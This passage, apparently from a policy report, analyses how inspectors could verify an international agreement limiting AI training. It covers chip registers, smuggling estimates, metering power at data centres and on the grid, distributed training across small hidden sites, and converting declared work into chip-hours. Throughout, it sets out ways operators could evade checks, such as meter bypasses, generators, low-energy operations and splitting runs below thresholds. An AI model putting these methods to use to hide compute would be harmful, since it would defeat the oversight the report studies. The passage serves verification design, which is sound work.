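Another method is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own version. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only once chips are running and connected to a network, so it would miss a theft in transit. An operator could also delay the answers to obscure a chip's location, or use very fast private lines to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

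### The opening inventory

Manufacturers could enter every new chip in a register as it leaves the factory. But they have already sold millions of chips without registering them, so the hardest number to establish is the stock on the day the agreement begins. If a state left 10,000 chips out of its first declaration, its later accounts could all balance without them.

Scher and colleagues would start with mandatory reporting by owners and compare the reports with several years of manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. They argue that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Authorities would register the largest clusters first:

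| Clusters larger than | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. A few large sites hold most AI chips, so checking the largest sites first would cover most of the stock quickly. The remaining small clusters would take much longer.

Public data gives some idea of how many chips can already be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to an owner and identified facilities housing about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million without a traced owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners.

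Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the units are almost certainly H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses to measure computing capacity. An April 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of the total, which fits a stock of about 20 million. An inspector has to count physical chips, and their number can differ greatly from the number of H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. A register therefore has to list each chip's model as well as its serial number.

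The 20.2 million figure appears to describe the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If manufacturers began registering all new chips today and growth continued at that rate, chips from before the register would make up about 38 percent of capacity after one year and 15 percent after two. The number of untracked chips would not fall, however, and an agreement that slowed production would also slow the decline in their share.

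The share of located chips is low partly because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large facilities. Epoch AI also cautions that its ownership data leaves out unsold stock, and that chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation. The sales totals are also estimates, because Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip and Epoch AI's *Methodology* infers quantities from revenue and prices. Inspectors with access to company records could replace many of these estimates with counts.

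Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, which would be ten times the size of Site A. The bound is weak, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. A company recorded as buying a million chips could keep some of them at a secret site.

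### Smuggled chips

US export controls have already given some chip sellers and buyers a reason to keep chips out of the records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip diversion. The first, about 530,000, starts from known cases and assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the total, a rate influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each is likely to handle. The estimates are reasonably close, but each could be too high or too low by a factor of about three.

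Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and in 2025 an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates offer only limited independent support, since ChinaTalk built on the think tank's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model. In September 2026 the investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records and concluded that the diverted chips it found almost certainly understate the true volume.

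The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China appear to cover only legal imports and domestic production. Adding the smuggling estimate would raise China's share of the 20.2 million from about 6 percent to about 9 percent. Epoch AI separately used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China. A verifier would make this kind of comparison, although these figures cover different periods and their closeness may be partly coincidence.

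Smuggled chips could still be declared under an agreement. Selling them within China is not illegal, so the government could ask owners to register them, and Scher and colleagues suggest compensation or subsidized electricity as an incentive. But smuggled chips would also be an obvious choice for a government that wanted to build a secret cluster, because they never appeared in its official import records.

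### South Africa's past production

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA had to judge whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had produced over more than a decade.

Inspectors went through the enrichment plant's old operating records and calculated how much enriched uranium it could have made. The uranium-235 that entered the plant should equal the total in its enriched product and waste. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After studying the records more closely, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

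The case shows that inspectors can check an opening inventory years later, but South Africa wanted to convince them and gave them extensive access to records and former staff. A less cooperative state could withhold or falsify its files. For AI chips, many of the most useful records belong to manufacturers in other countries, where the state under inspection can't easily alter them. Those records are most reliable up to the first sale, and many chips have since been resold.

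## Checking power use against the chips and the grid

Once inspectors have counted Site A's chips, the verifier can calculate how much electricity the declared month of work should have used and compare that with the meter reading. Chips that a state left off its register also need electricity, so a similar comparison on the power grid might help find them.

### Expected energy at a declared site

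The energy equation needs realistic figures for the chips' draw and the site's overhead. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.28 kW per chip, but real servers use less. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered one at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and recorded these median values:

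| What the server was doing | Server (kW) | Per chip (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (idle) | 1.86 | 0.23 |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 | 0.59 |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 | 0.78 |
| Training a language model | 7.92 | 0.99 |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 | 1.05 |

Most of the idle power probably goes to ordinary processors, memory and fans. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured only 0.07 kW for an idle H100 by itself. The chips can report their own power use, but these readings leave out the rest of the server and can be off by about 5 percent.

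For Site A, assume 1 kW for a working chip and 0.3 kW for an idle one, slightly above the measured value to allow for network equipment. Assume also an overhead of 1.25, so that cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to what the servers use. The declaration then implies about 84 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for the month:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training and inference | 65.1 | 65.1 |
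| Idle or failed | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Cooling and electrical losses | | 16.8 |
| Site total | 72.0 | 84.0 |

If the "idle" chips had been working all along, the total would be 90 GWh. The secret run of 5 million chip-hours in the earlier example would account for 4.4 GWh of that 6 GWh difference.

### Where to put the meters

An electricity meter with an error of 0.5 percent would misstate Site A's use by about 0.4 GWh, which is small compared with 4.4 GWh. Uncertainty about the overhead matters more, because if the verifier knows it only to within 0.05, the expected total could be wrong by 3.4 GWh. An operator could use 3.8 million supposedly idle chip-hours for training without exceeding that margin. Overhead is hard to know precisely because cooling needs vary with weather and equipment.

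The power a working chip draws is also uncertain. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses measured data to build a formula that predicts a server's power from the rate at which it computes. The formula's predictions were off by 11.4 percent on average, against 27 to 37 percent for estimates based on the manufacturer's rating. That is a large improvement for planning a power supply, but 11.4 percent of the energy for Site A's declared work is 7.4 GWh, which is more than the difference in energy use between idle and working chips.

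Inference makes this worse, because chips serving users work in bursts and wait in between. If Site A's inference really averaged 0.8 kW per chip, the declared month would use 76.5 GWh. The operator could then secretly run every idle chip and still use only 82.5 GWh, less than the 84 GWh the verifier expected. The verifier therefore has to measure the power draw of Site A's own servers while they run the declared jobs.

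Meters on the server racks would remove the overhead from the comparison. An error of 0.5 percent would then be 0.3 GWh, and the verifier could also check particular machines. Suppose the operator declares that 9,600 chips sat idle all month, which would account for nearly all of the 6.9 million chip-hours. Their racks should draw 0.3 kW per chip, compared with 1 kW if the chips were training. Even a poor meter would show a threefold difference. Idle time is often scattered across short gaps between jobs, so the verifier would need frequent readings to compare with the operator's log. Latif and colleagues took a reading every minute from the power strips in the rack.

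The verifier still needs the whole-site meter because rack meters measure only the racks they are attached to. A hidden server room's power use would look like cooling. An unexplained 0.05 in Site A's overhead is an average of 4.7 megawatts (MW), enough for about 3,700 working chips and their cooling. Separate meters on the chillers and pumps would make those chips much harder to hide.

So far the comparison uses only total energy. Second-to-second changes in power may also help to tell training from inference, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

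### Hidden cables, generators and batteries

An operator could power some racks through a cable that bypasses the meters. Inspectors can trace the wiring, and Baker and colleagues suggest cameras to show whether anyone tampers with the verifier's equipment. The utility's readings are another check. If the line to Site A delivers more electricity than the site's meters record, some of it is bypassing them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) suggests that combining grid readings with power monitoring inside declared sites could place tight limits on hidden computing there.

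Inspectors could also measure heat. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Inspectors could estimate how much energy the servers used from the flow and temperature of the cooling water, much as the IAEA does at some research reactors. The secret run would raise the servers' heat by only about 5 percent, so the measurement would have to be accurate to within a few percent.

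A generator would keep the extra power off the utility's meter, and large data centers already have backup generators. But a diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so 4.4 GWh would take 1.1 million liters of fuel, more than one large tanker truckload a day. Gas from a pipeline would be harder to notice. Inspectors could put meters on the generators and seal any that the site uses only in emergencies.

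Batteries only move energy from one time to another. To supply the secret run for a month without recharging, a battery would have to hold as much electricity as all of Site A uses in a day and a half. A much smaller battery could smooth out the second-to-second pattern of power use, so batteries are a bigger problem for checks that rely on that pattern than for checks of the monthly total.

### Splitting a run across small sites

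*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 MW, based on the manufacturer's rating, and lists power grid analysis as one way to find large data centers. A state that wants to hide chips has little reason to put 100,000 of them in one building, since it could spread them over many small sites.

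Until recently, splitting a training run across several sites was impractical, because the chips had to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods, such as DiLoCo, need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then send each other a compressed record of how their copies changed, average the changes and continue.

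Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated what splitting a training run across multiple sites would cost a developer trying to evade the MIRI draft. Each site stays within the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so it does not have to register. The sites communicate over 100-megabit internet connections, and the run can last about two years.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost |
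|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

At 10^25 FLOP, splitting the run costs about three times as much as using a single cluster. Costs rise steeply for larger runs because thousands of copies of the model diverge between exchanges and each site has too little memory for a suitably large model. Rahman estimates that a split run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than one trained efficiently in a single cluster with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

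These are extrapolations, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the largest in the table. The cost depends heavily on the internet connection. Parshall adapted Rahman's simulator, assuming a connection ten times as fast and no limit on memory, and found that 131 sites with 16 chips each could do 10^26 FLOP. Their hardware would cost about $106 million at Rahman's prices. Rahman considers the cost of better internet negligible next to that of the chips, so a verifier should plan for the cheaper version.

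Rahman writes that regulators could not find such small sites by their heat or electricity use. Parshall examined the electricity part of that claim in detail.

### Energy balance on the grid

A site with 16 H100s uses about 16 kW for its servers. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, a much larger share than at Site A, because a small site would probably rely on ordinary air conditioning. The total is about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 average American households use.

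Utilities can look for a load like this by comparing meters at different points on the grid. All the electricity that enters a section of the grid either reaches a customer or turns into heat in the wires and transformers, so if every customer has an honest meter:

upstream reading = sum of downstream readings + losses

If a power line delivers more electricity than customers' meters and expected losses account for, either someone took the difference without a meter recording it or there is an error. Suppose a line leaving a local substation delivers an average of 3,000 kW, the customers' meters add up to 2,880 kW, and the utility expects to lose 94 kW. The remaining 26 kW could be going to a hidden site.

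It could also be an error in the estimated losses, which utilities calculate instead of measuring. Parshall cites a British test in which losses calculated from half-hourly readings were 9 to 24 percent too low. For this line, that would be an error of roughly 8 to 23 kW, nearly as large as the hidden load.

A sudden change is easier to detect than a constant load, because a fixed error in the estimated losses cancels out when readings from before and after are compared. Parshall tried this with data from the California Institute of Technology's campus network. The power left after subtracting the downstream readings typically varied by about 4 to 5 kW, so a 26 kW load switching on stood out. But about once a day it jumped by 19 to 24 kW with no hidden site involved, which is only slightly less than the 26 kW load. A site that was already running when monitoring began would look like part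 of the normal losses until it stopped or restarted. Nobody has tried the method on an ordinary utility line with hundreds or thousands of customers.

The best precedent comes from British Columbia, where indoor cannabis growers stole electricity from the utility BC Hydro. By the early 2010s they were taking about 850 GWh a year, or 1.6 percent of what the utility sold. Parshall estimates from police records that each location drew about 20 to 40 kW, similar to a 16-chip site, and that there were about 4,000 locations at the peak.

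To detect electricity theft, BC Hydro compared readings from its customers' smart meters with readings taken further up the grid. It first planned to install 30,000 grid meters but settled on about 9,000 measuring points, mostly devices it already had. Each main distribution line had about six of these points and served an average of 1,300 customers. Software ranked the discrepancies, and field crews went to the suspicious sections to confirm theft before the utility called the police.

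Theft fell by more than 80 percent, but BC Hydro credits the whole smart-meter program. Theft had been declining since 2012, helped by better analysis of customer and transformer meters, and the utility began adding the grid devices to its search only in October 2014. The case shows that a utility can find many hidden loads of this size, but it is weaker evidence that the energy balance itself works.

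The growers were also easier to find than a careful AI developer would be, because they were stealing electricity. If a hidden site pays for its electricity, its use appears in both the upstream reading and a customer's reading, so comparing them shows no discrepancy.

### Sites with their own meter

Someone looking for paying customers has to examine the customers' own readings. Parshall rules out houses as hiding places because 26 kW would be conspicuous on a home meter. Sacramento's utility reportedly gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, one-seventh as much, to help them look for cannabis growers. (The figure comes from a lawsuit against the utility.)

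A training site is easier to hide among businesses, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. But most businesses use much less power at night, while a training site runs at a nearly constant level. Parshall measures this difference with the load factor, average use divided by peak use, which is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training site.

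Among buildings that average at least 50 kW, very few have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Parshall found 6 among 796 measured buildings, or 0.8 percent, and practically none in a computer model of US buildings. The measured buildings are not a representative sample, and neither figure covers buildings between 25 and 50 kW. If 0.8 percent held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit, a manageable number.

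The operator could switch the chips off at night to look like an ordinary business. But running them half the time would halve the computing, so the operator would need twice as many chips and sites.

### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A better way to hide the chips is to put them inside a factory, hospital or office that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much as the hidden site, because the extra load would be noticeable at a smaller one. About 235,000 places in the United States are large enough to hide 16 chips this way. Their meters would not show which of them were hiding chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random.

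The more hidden sites a developer needs, the more likely inspectors are to find one. Parshall calculates the number of visits needed with the formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium, treating possible hosts as the cans and hidden sites as the cans a thief has tampered with. Parshall then divides the result by the chance that a visit to a host with a hidden site detects it. If 131 of 235,000 hosts have hidden sites and visits always detect them, inspectors would need to visit about 2.3 percent of the hosts over the two-year run, or just under 2,700 a year, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

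Larger hidden sites would not help the developer much. A single site with 2,048 chips could complete the same run in two years, but it would draw 3.3 MW. Fewer than a thousand places in the country could hide that much power use, so inspectors would need only 329 visits a year.

The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Case | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, 131 sites, every visit succeeds | 2,649 |
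| The same, but half of visits to the right host fail | 5,297 |
| Inspectors do not know how large the hidden sites are | 6,748 |
| Half of visits fail, and meter data misses some sites at smaller hosts | about 10,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP, 13 sites | 24,112 |
| 10^24 FLOP, 2 sites | about 91,000 |

The last row applies Parshall's formula to the MIRI draft's limit on training runs, which Parshall did not examine. With only two sites to find, inspectors would have to visit more than three-quarters of all possible hosts. Random inspections are therefore a plausible way to catch very large runs but would be a poor way to enforce the draft's limit.

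A limit on memory would make the inspectors' work easier. Rahman points out that 50 older A100 chips count as fewer than 16 H100-equivalents but have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s, so a site using them can train a larger model. Rahman therefore proposes requiring any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s to be registered. Under that limit, Parshall's developer would need 298 small sites for a 10^26 run, and inspectors would need to make only about 1,200 visits a year.

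### Can inspectors find small sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as sites shrink, and they expect it to become much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Above that size, data centers need large cooling equipment that is visible from space. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. In one test, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found all those above 10 MW and none of the smaller ones.

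They are similarly pessimistic about electricity, arguing that a constant load of 100 kW would blend in with mid-size commercial customers, which they say number in the millions. That figure seems too high, because Parshall used the same 2018 government survey they cite and counted only 943,000 buildings averaging more than 25 kW. Fewer still must average 100 kW. They also don't estimate how many of those customers use power at a constant rate, although the constant load is what makes a stand-alone site conspicuous.

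But much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors could locate a particular small facility from its appearance or power use. Parshall agrees that grid data would not reveal a site behind a larger customer's meter, but asks whether inspectors could find at least one site out of a large number. Their chances improve as a run needs more sites, so Parshall's approach works best for large runs, while Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism is justified for runs that need only a few sites.

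Parshall's estimate also assumes that nobody has falsified the meter readings, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company on its own territory. But a government that was breaking an agreement could alter the utility's records or hide chips on military bases, where inspectors might not be allowed to choose buildings at random. A foreign verifier would need its own meters on the grid. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so metering them would be a far larger project than BC Hydro's.

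Parshall considers only sites that use grid power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that generating electricity privately would defeat this kind of monitoring at any scale. A 26 kW site would need only about 160 liters of diesel a day, and a government could supply much larger sites. Scher and Thiergart mention that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a site as large as Site A.

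More efficient chips will make hidden sites harder to notice even when they draw power from the grid. Parshall estimates that newer liquid-cooled chips with the capacity of 16 H100s would draw about 15 kW including cooling, compared with 26 kW for the H100s.

Finding a site might not be enough to stop the run either. Honest companies would own many unregistered clusters of the same size, and Rahman warns that inspectors who found a site in the run might be unable to prove it was part of something larger. Runs that use the newest training methods can also continue after losing some sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated way.

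The people involved may be a greater risk to the developer than the meters are. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two technicians could maintain 131 sites if the sites were close together. But electricians, internet providers and staff at the host sites might also notice the equipment. Rahman therefore rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private developers, but gives them a low rating against governments, because a foreign reward program cannot easily reach people on a state's secret project.

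## Matching chip-hours to declared training runs and other work

A verifier can count chips and meter power to work out how many chip-hours Site A had and roughly how many were used. It must then check that the declared work would have taken that many chip-hours. Site A's operator declared its training run in operations (5 × 10^25 FLOP), so the verifier has to convert operations into chip-hours.

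### From model size to chip-hours

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain how to estimate a run's size from these two quantities. To process one token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives:

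training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose Site A trained a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. The run would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) = 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the operator's declaration. The verifier can convert this to chip-hours as before. An H100 at 40 percent utilization does about 1.424 × 10^18 useful operations an hour (989 trillion a second × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds), so the run takes 35.1 million chip-hours, or about 48,800 chips running all month.

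The formula is fairly accurate for large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent.

Most of what the formula leaves out is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. Attention takes up a larger share of the work in small models that train on long texts. The figures in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) imply that attention makes up 22 percent of total operations for a model with about 7.5 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens. That count includes comparisons with later tokens, which language models normally ignore. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, which would lower the total for the same training by 11 percent. An agreement would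 therefore have to specify which comparisons to count.

Many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. If Site A's 500 billion parameters were the active part of a model with 2 trillion in total, a verifier that used the larger number would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of four.

The verifier also has to use the right peak rate. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the rates chip makers advertise often assume a shortcut that skips zeros in the model, which roughly doubles them. If the verifier used the doubled rate for the H100, Site A's run would seem to need only 17.6 million chip-hours, and the other half would look like undeclared work. Published utilization figures can cause a similar error. *Format-Aware Fusion* reports utilization for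 training with 4-bit numbers as a share of the 16-bit peak. A verifier who combined that figure with the much higher 4-bit peak would calculate too few hours.

### Why utilization is hard to establish

The verifier can look up a chip's peak rate and check the size of the model and its data by examining them and rerunning parts of the training. Utilization is harder to check because it depends on how well the operator's engineers arranged the work.

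Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that exchanging data takes 10 to 15 percent of the time in one common setup with 64 chips, and that dividing a model into four stages leaves chips idle for another 15 to 25 percent. On a 512-chip cluster, a job can run two to three times slower if it is assigned to scattered machines instead of neighboring ones.

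The guide recommends aiming for more than 40 percent utilization in training, and Baker and colleagues write that developers commonly reach about 50 percent. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language models. Several figures published in 2026 are around the bottom of that range. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of 18.7 to 20.7 percent for two small language models on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the main training stage of a model on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Leading companies may reach higher utilization, but Erben and colleagues note that developers may treat their figures as confidential.

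For Site A's run, these differences have a large effect:

| Utilization | Chip-hours for 5 × 10^25 FLOP (millions) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 23.4 |
| 50% | 28.1 |
| 40% | 35.1 |
| 21% | 66.9 |
| 18% | 78.0 |

At 18 percent, the run would not even fit into the 72 million chip-hours that Site A has in a month.

Developers also measure utilization in different ways. Beam's 21 percent applies when training is running smoothly. Its average was 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts were included. By contrast, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours lowered utilization by only about 1 percent when Meta trained Llama 3. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports the highest rate observed for each setup, which is useful to engineers but would be misleading as a monthly average. If Site A's 40 percent were a figure for smooth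 running and restarts reduced it by one-seventh, as they did Beam's, its average would be about 34 percent and the run would take 41.0 million chip-hours. The extra 5.9 million is more than the secret run used in the earlier example.

Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In a run as large as Site A's, even that small a variation would amount to 350,000 to 700,000 chip-hours.

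Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of a run's size, one from parameters and tokens and one from chips, hours, peak rate and utilization. In 23 published cases, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model is above a legal threshold, since thresholds are usually set in powers of ten. But for Site A's run, a difference of that size would be 14 million chip-hours, nearly three times the secret run. Inspectors with access to complete logs should be able to do better.

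The comparison can also be circular. Developers normally calculate utilization by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the peak rate. If the verifier uses that figure to estimate the size of the run from its chip-hours, it will get back the number calculated from parameters and tokens. The two would agree even if the operator had declared too many hours. The verifier therefore needs a utilization figure that doesn't depend on the declared hours, such as one obtained by timing the same code on chips it controls.

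### Three ways to compare the totals

Baker and colleagues observe that there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, even with sensors attached. They propose three ways to compare the work a site declares with the work its chips did:

| Option | What the verifier measures | What the declared work accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization), with a high estimate of utilization |
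| B. Estimate operations from power | Hardware operations | Model operations × (hardware utilization ÷ utilization), with a low estimate of the ratio |
| C. Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose physical signature matches a verified job |

Model operations are the steps required to train or run the model. Hardware operations also include steps that the chips repeat, and hardware utilization is the share of the chips' peak rate achieved when these repeats are counted. All three options depend on a separate check that the declared work took place.

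**Option A** needs the least equipment. Electricity meters on the units that power each server could record when its chips are active, and cameras and tamper-evident packaging could protect the meters. The verifier also needs a figure it trusts for the chips' peak rate. A chip maker might collude with an operator in its own country, so Baker and colleagues suggest testing the chips against known ones, or taking some apart to scan their circuits.

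Choosing the utilization is difficult. A verifier could use the best result known for similar work on a similar cluster, or calculate what should be achievable. It would choose a high figure so that an operator couldn't gain hidden hours by working more efficiently than expected. But suppose the verifier assumes 50 percent and Site A's honest operator achieved only 40. The verifier would calculate that the run needed 28.1 million chip-hours, when it actually used 35.1 million. The unexplained 7 million would be enough for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP. With any single assumed figure, the verifier will either accuse some inefficient operators or leave room for efficient ones to cheat.

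Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable utilization instead of an extreme one. The verifier could also help inefficient operators improve. Governments might object to giving a rival technical help, but payment could make up for this, and efficiency can only improve so far. The operator could also submit a version of its code that runs at the original speed, so that the verifier can time it, but a small test cluster would not reproduce all the delays of a run on 48,800 chips.

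**Option B** starts from the electricity the chips use:

hardware operations = power × operations per unit of energy, added up over the period

The verifier then has to allow for repeated work. During training, chips need many intermediate results twice, and developers often have the chips recalculate them to save memory. If the chips repeat the whole first pass through the model, they do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and the ratio of hardware to model operations is 1.33. Site A's chips would then do 6.7 × 10^25 operations for a model that needs 5 × 10^25. A verifier that didn't account for the repeated work would find 1.7 × 10^25 operations unexplained, even though the operator was honest.

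An agreement could set a maximum ratio for operators. Banning all repeats would make training considerably less efficient and would conflict with option A, which assumes that the operator trains as efficiently as possible. Option B is better suited to inference, where chips normally repeat nothing.

The larger problem is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, the clock speed, the temperature and how much data moves in and out of memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) covers only work limited by the chip's speed of calculation, because in work limited by memory a chip can stay busy while its utilization falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much work an operator could hide by choosing low-energy operations. On the A100, an older Nvidia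 chip, they hid work equal to about two-fifths of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work could have. They calculate that this kind of check can't rule out even larger amounts. Further checks and assumptions reduce the hidden share to a few percent, but some require sensors that nobody can deploy yet.

Even a good model of energy use may only narrow down what a chip did to a list of possibilities. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example in which one server's measurements are consistent with either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and a second server's with either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but secretly do 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. To prevent this, the verifier could require operators to assign each job to the server that does it more efficiently.

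**Option C** doesn't require knowing the utilization or the ratio of repeated work. Each job has a physical signature, such as the way its power draw or data traffic changes over time. If chips show the signature of Site A's declared run for 35.1 million chip-hours, the run accounts for all of those chip-hours, however inefficient it was. The verifier would learn what signature to expect by running the job on similar hardware or by modeling it. This option needs much more detailed measurements than a monthly energy total.

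An operator might defeat option C by running a declared job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature. Secret features in the verifier's test hardware could also mislead the verifier about what to expect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is among the early tests of the method. Option C could also support option A, because a trick that pushes utilization above the assumed level may change the job's signature.

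For Site A, combining A and C seems the most practical. The verifier could estimate how long the run should have taken and use signatures to check whether any extra hours belonged to the same run. Measuring power would still help tell idle chips from working ones, as in the previous section, but it is a poor way to count operations.

### Work that is harder to convert

Site A's declared training run is the easy part of its account to check. The operator also declares 30 million chip-hours of inference, and other sites may do several kinds of work that the training formula doesn't cover.

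**Inference** takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, because it doesn't update the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10^12 operations per token. If Site A's chips averaged 10 percent utilization, 30 million chip-hours would process about 10.7 trillion tokens, and the operator should have records of roughly that many. At 15 percent utilization, the same tokens would take 20 million chip-hours. Low utilization can be legitimate, since demand varies and a company may accept less output per chip in exchange for faster answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could confirm that answers arrive quickly.

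Reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer uses scores for those attempts to adjust the model. Applying the training formula only to the adjustment step can miss most of the computing. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the move took about 10^11, or less than 0.2 percent of the total. Language models are a less extreme case, but the Chinese company DeepSeek is estimated to have spent about 20 percent of the computing for its R1 model on training after the main run.

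A single utilization figure would not help a verifier much here. *ThunderSync* (2026) explains that overlapping the generation and training steps raises the training step's measured utilization without making any chip calculate faster, because the same work is divided by a shorter total time. The verifier would need separate counts of the tokens the model produced and the tokens it trained on, as well as records of which chips did which job.

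**Experiments and failed runs** are numerous and irregular. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects leading companies to track their computing closely for cost reasons, but considers it difficult to sort the uses into categories such as main training, experiments, testing and internal use of finished models. A crashed run leaves no finished model to examine, although saved copies and logs may survive. Converting thousands of small jobs to chip-hours one by one would be impractical, so a verifier could instead accept the chip-hours in the operator's job records, check a random sample in detail and limit the category's size.

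Recommendation models, which choose what shopping or video sites show their users, can have very low utilization. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43 percent for one such model and describes low figures as common for this type. A verifier who assumed 40 percent utilization would account for only one twenty-eighth of the time the job took. The operator should therefore declare the type of job, and the verifier should use a separate utilization range for each type.

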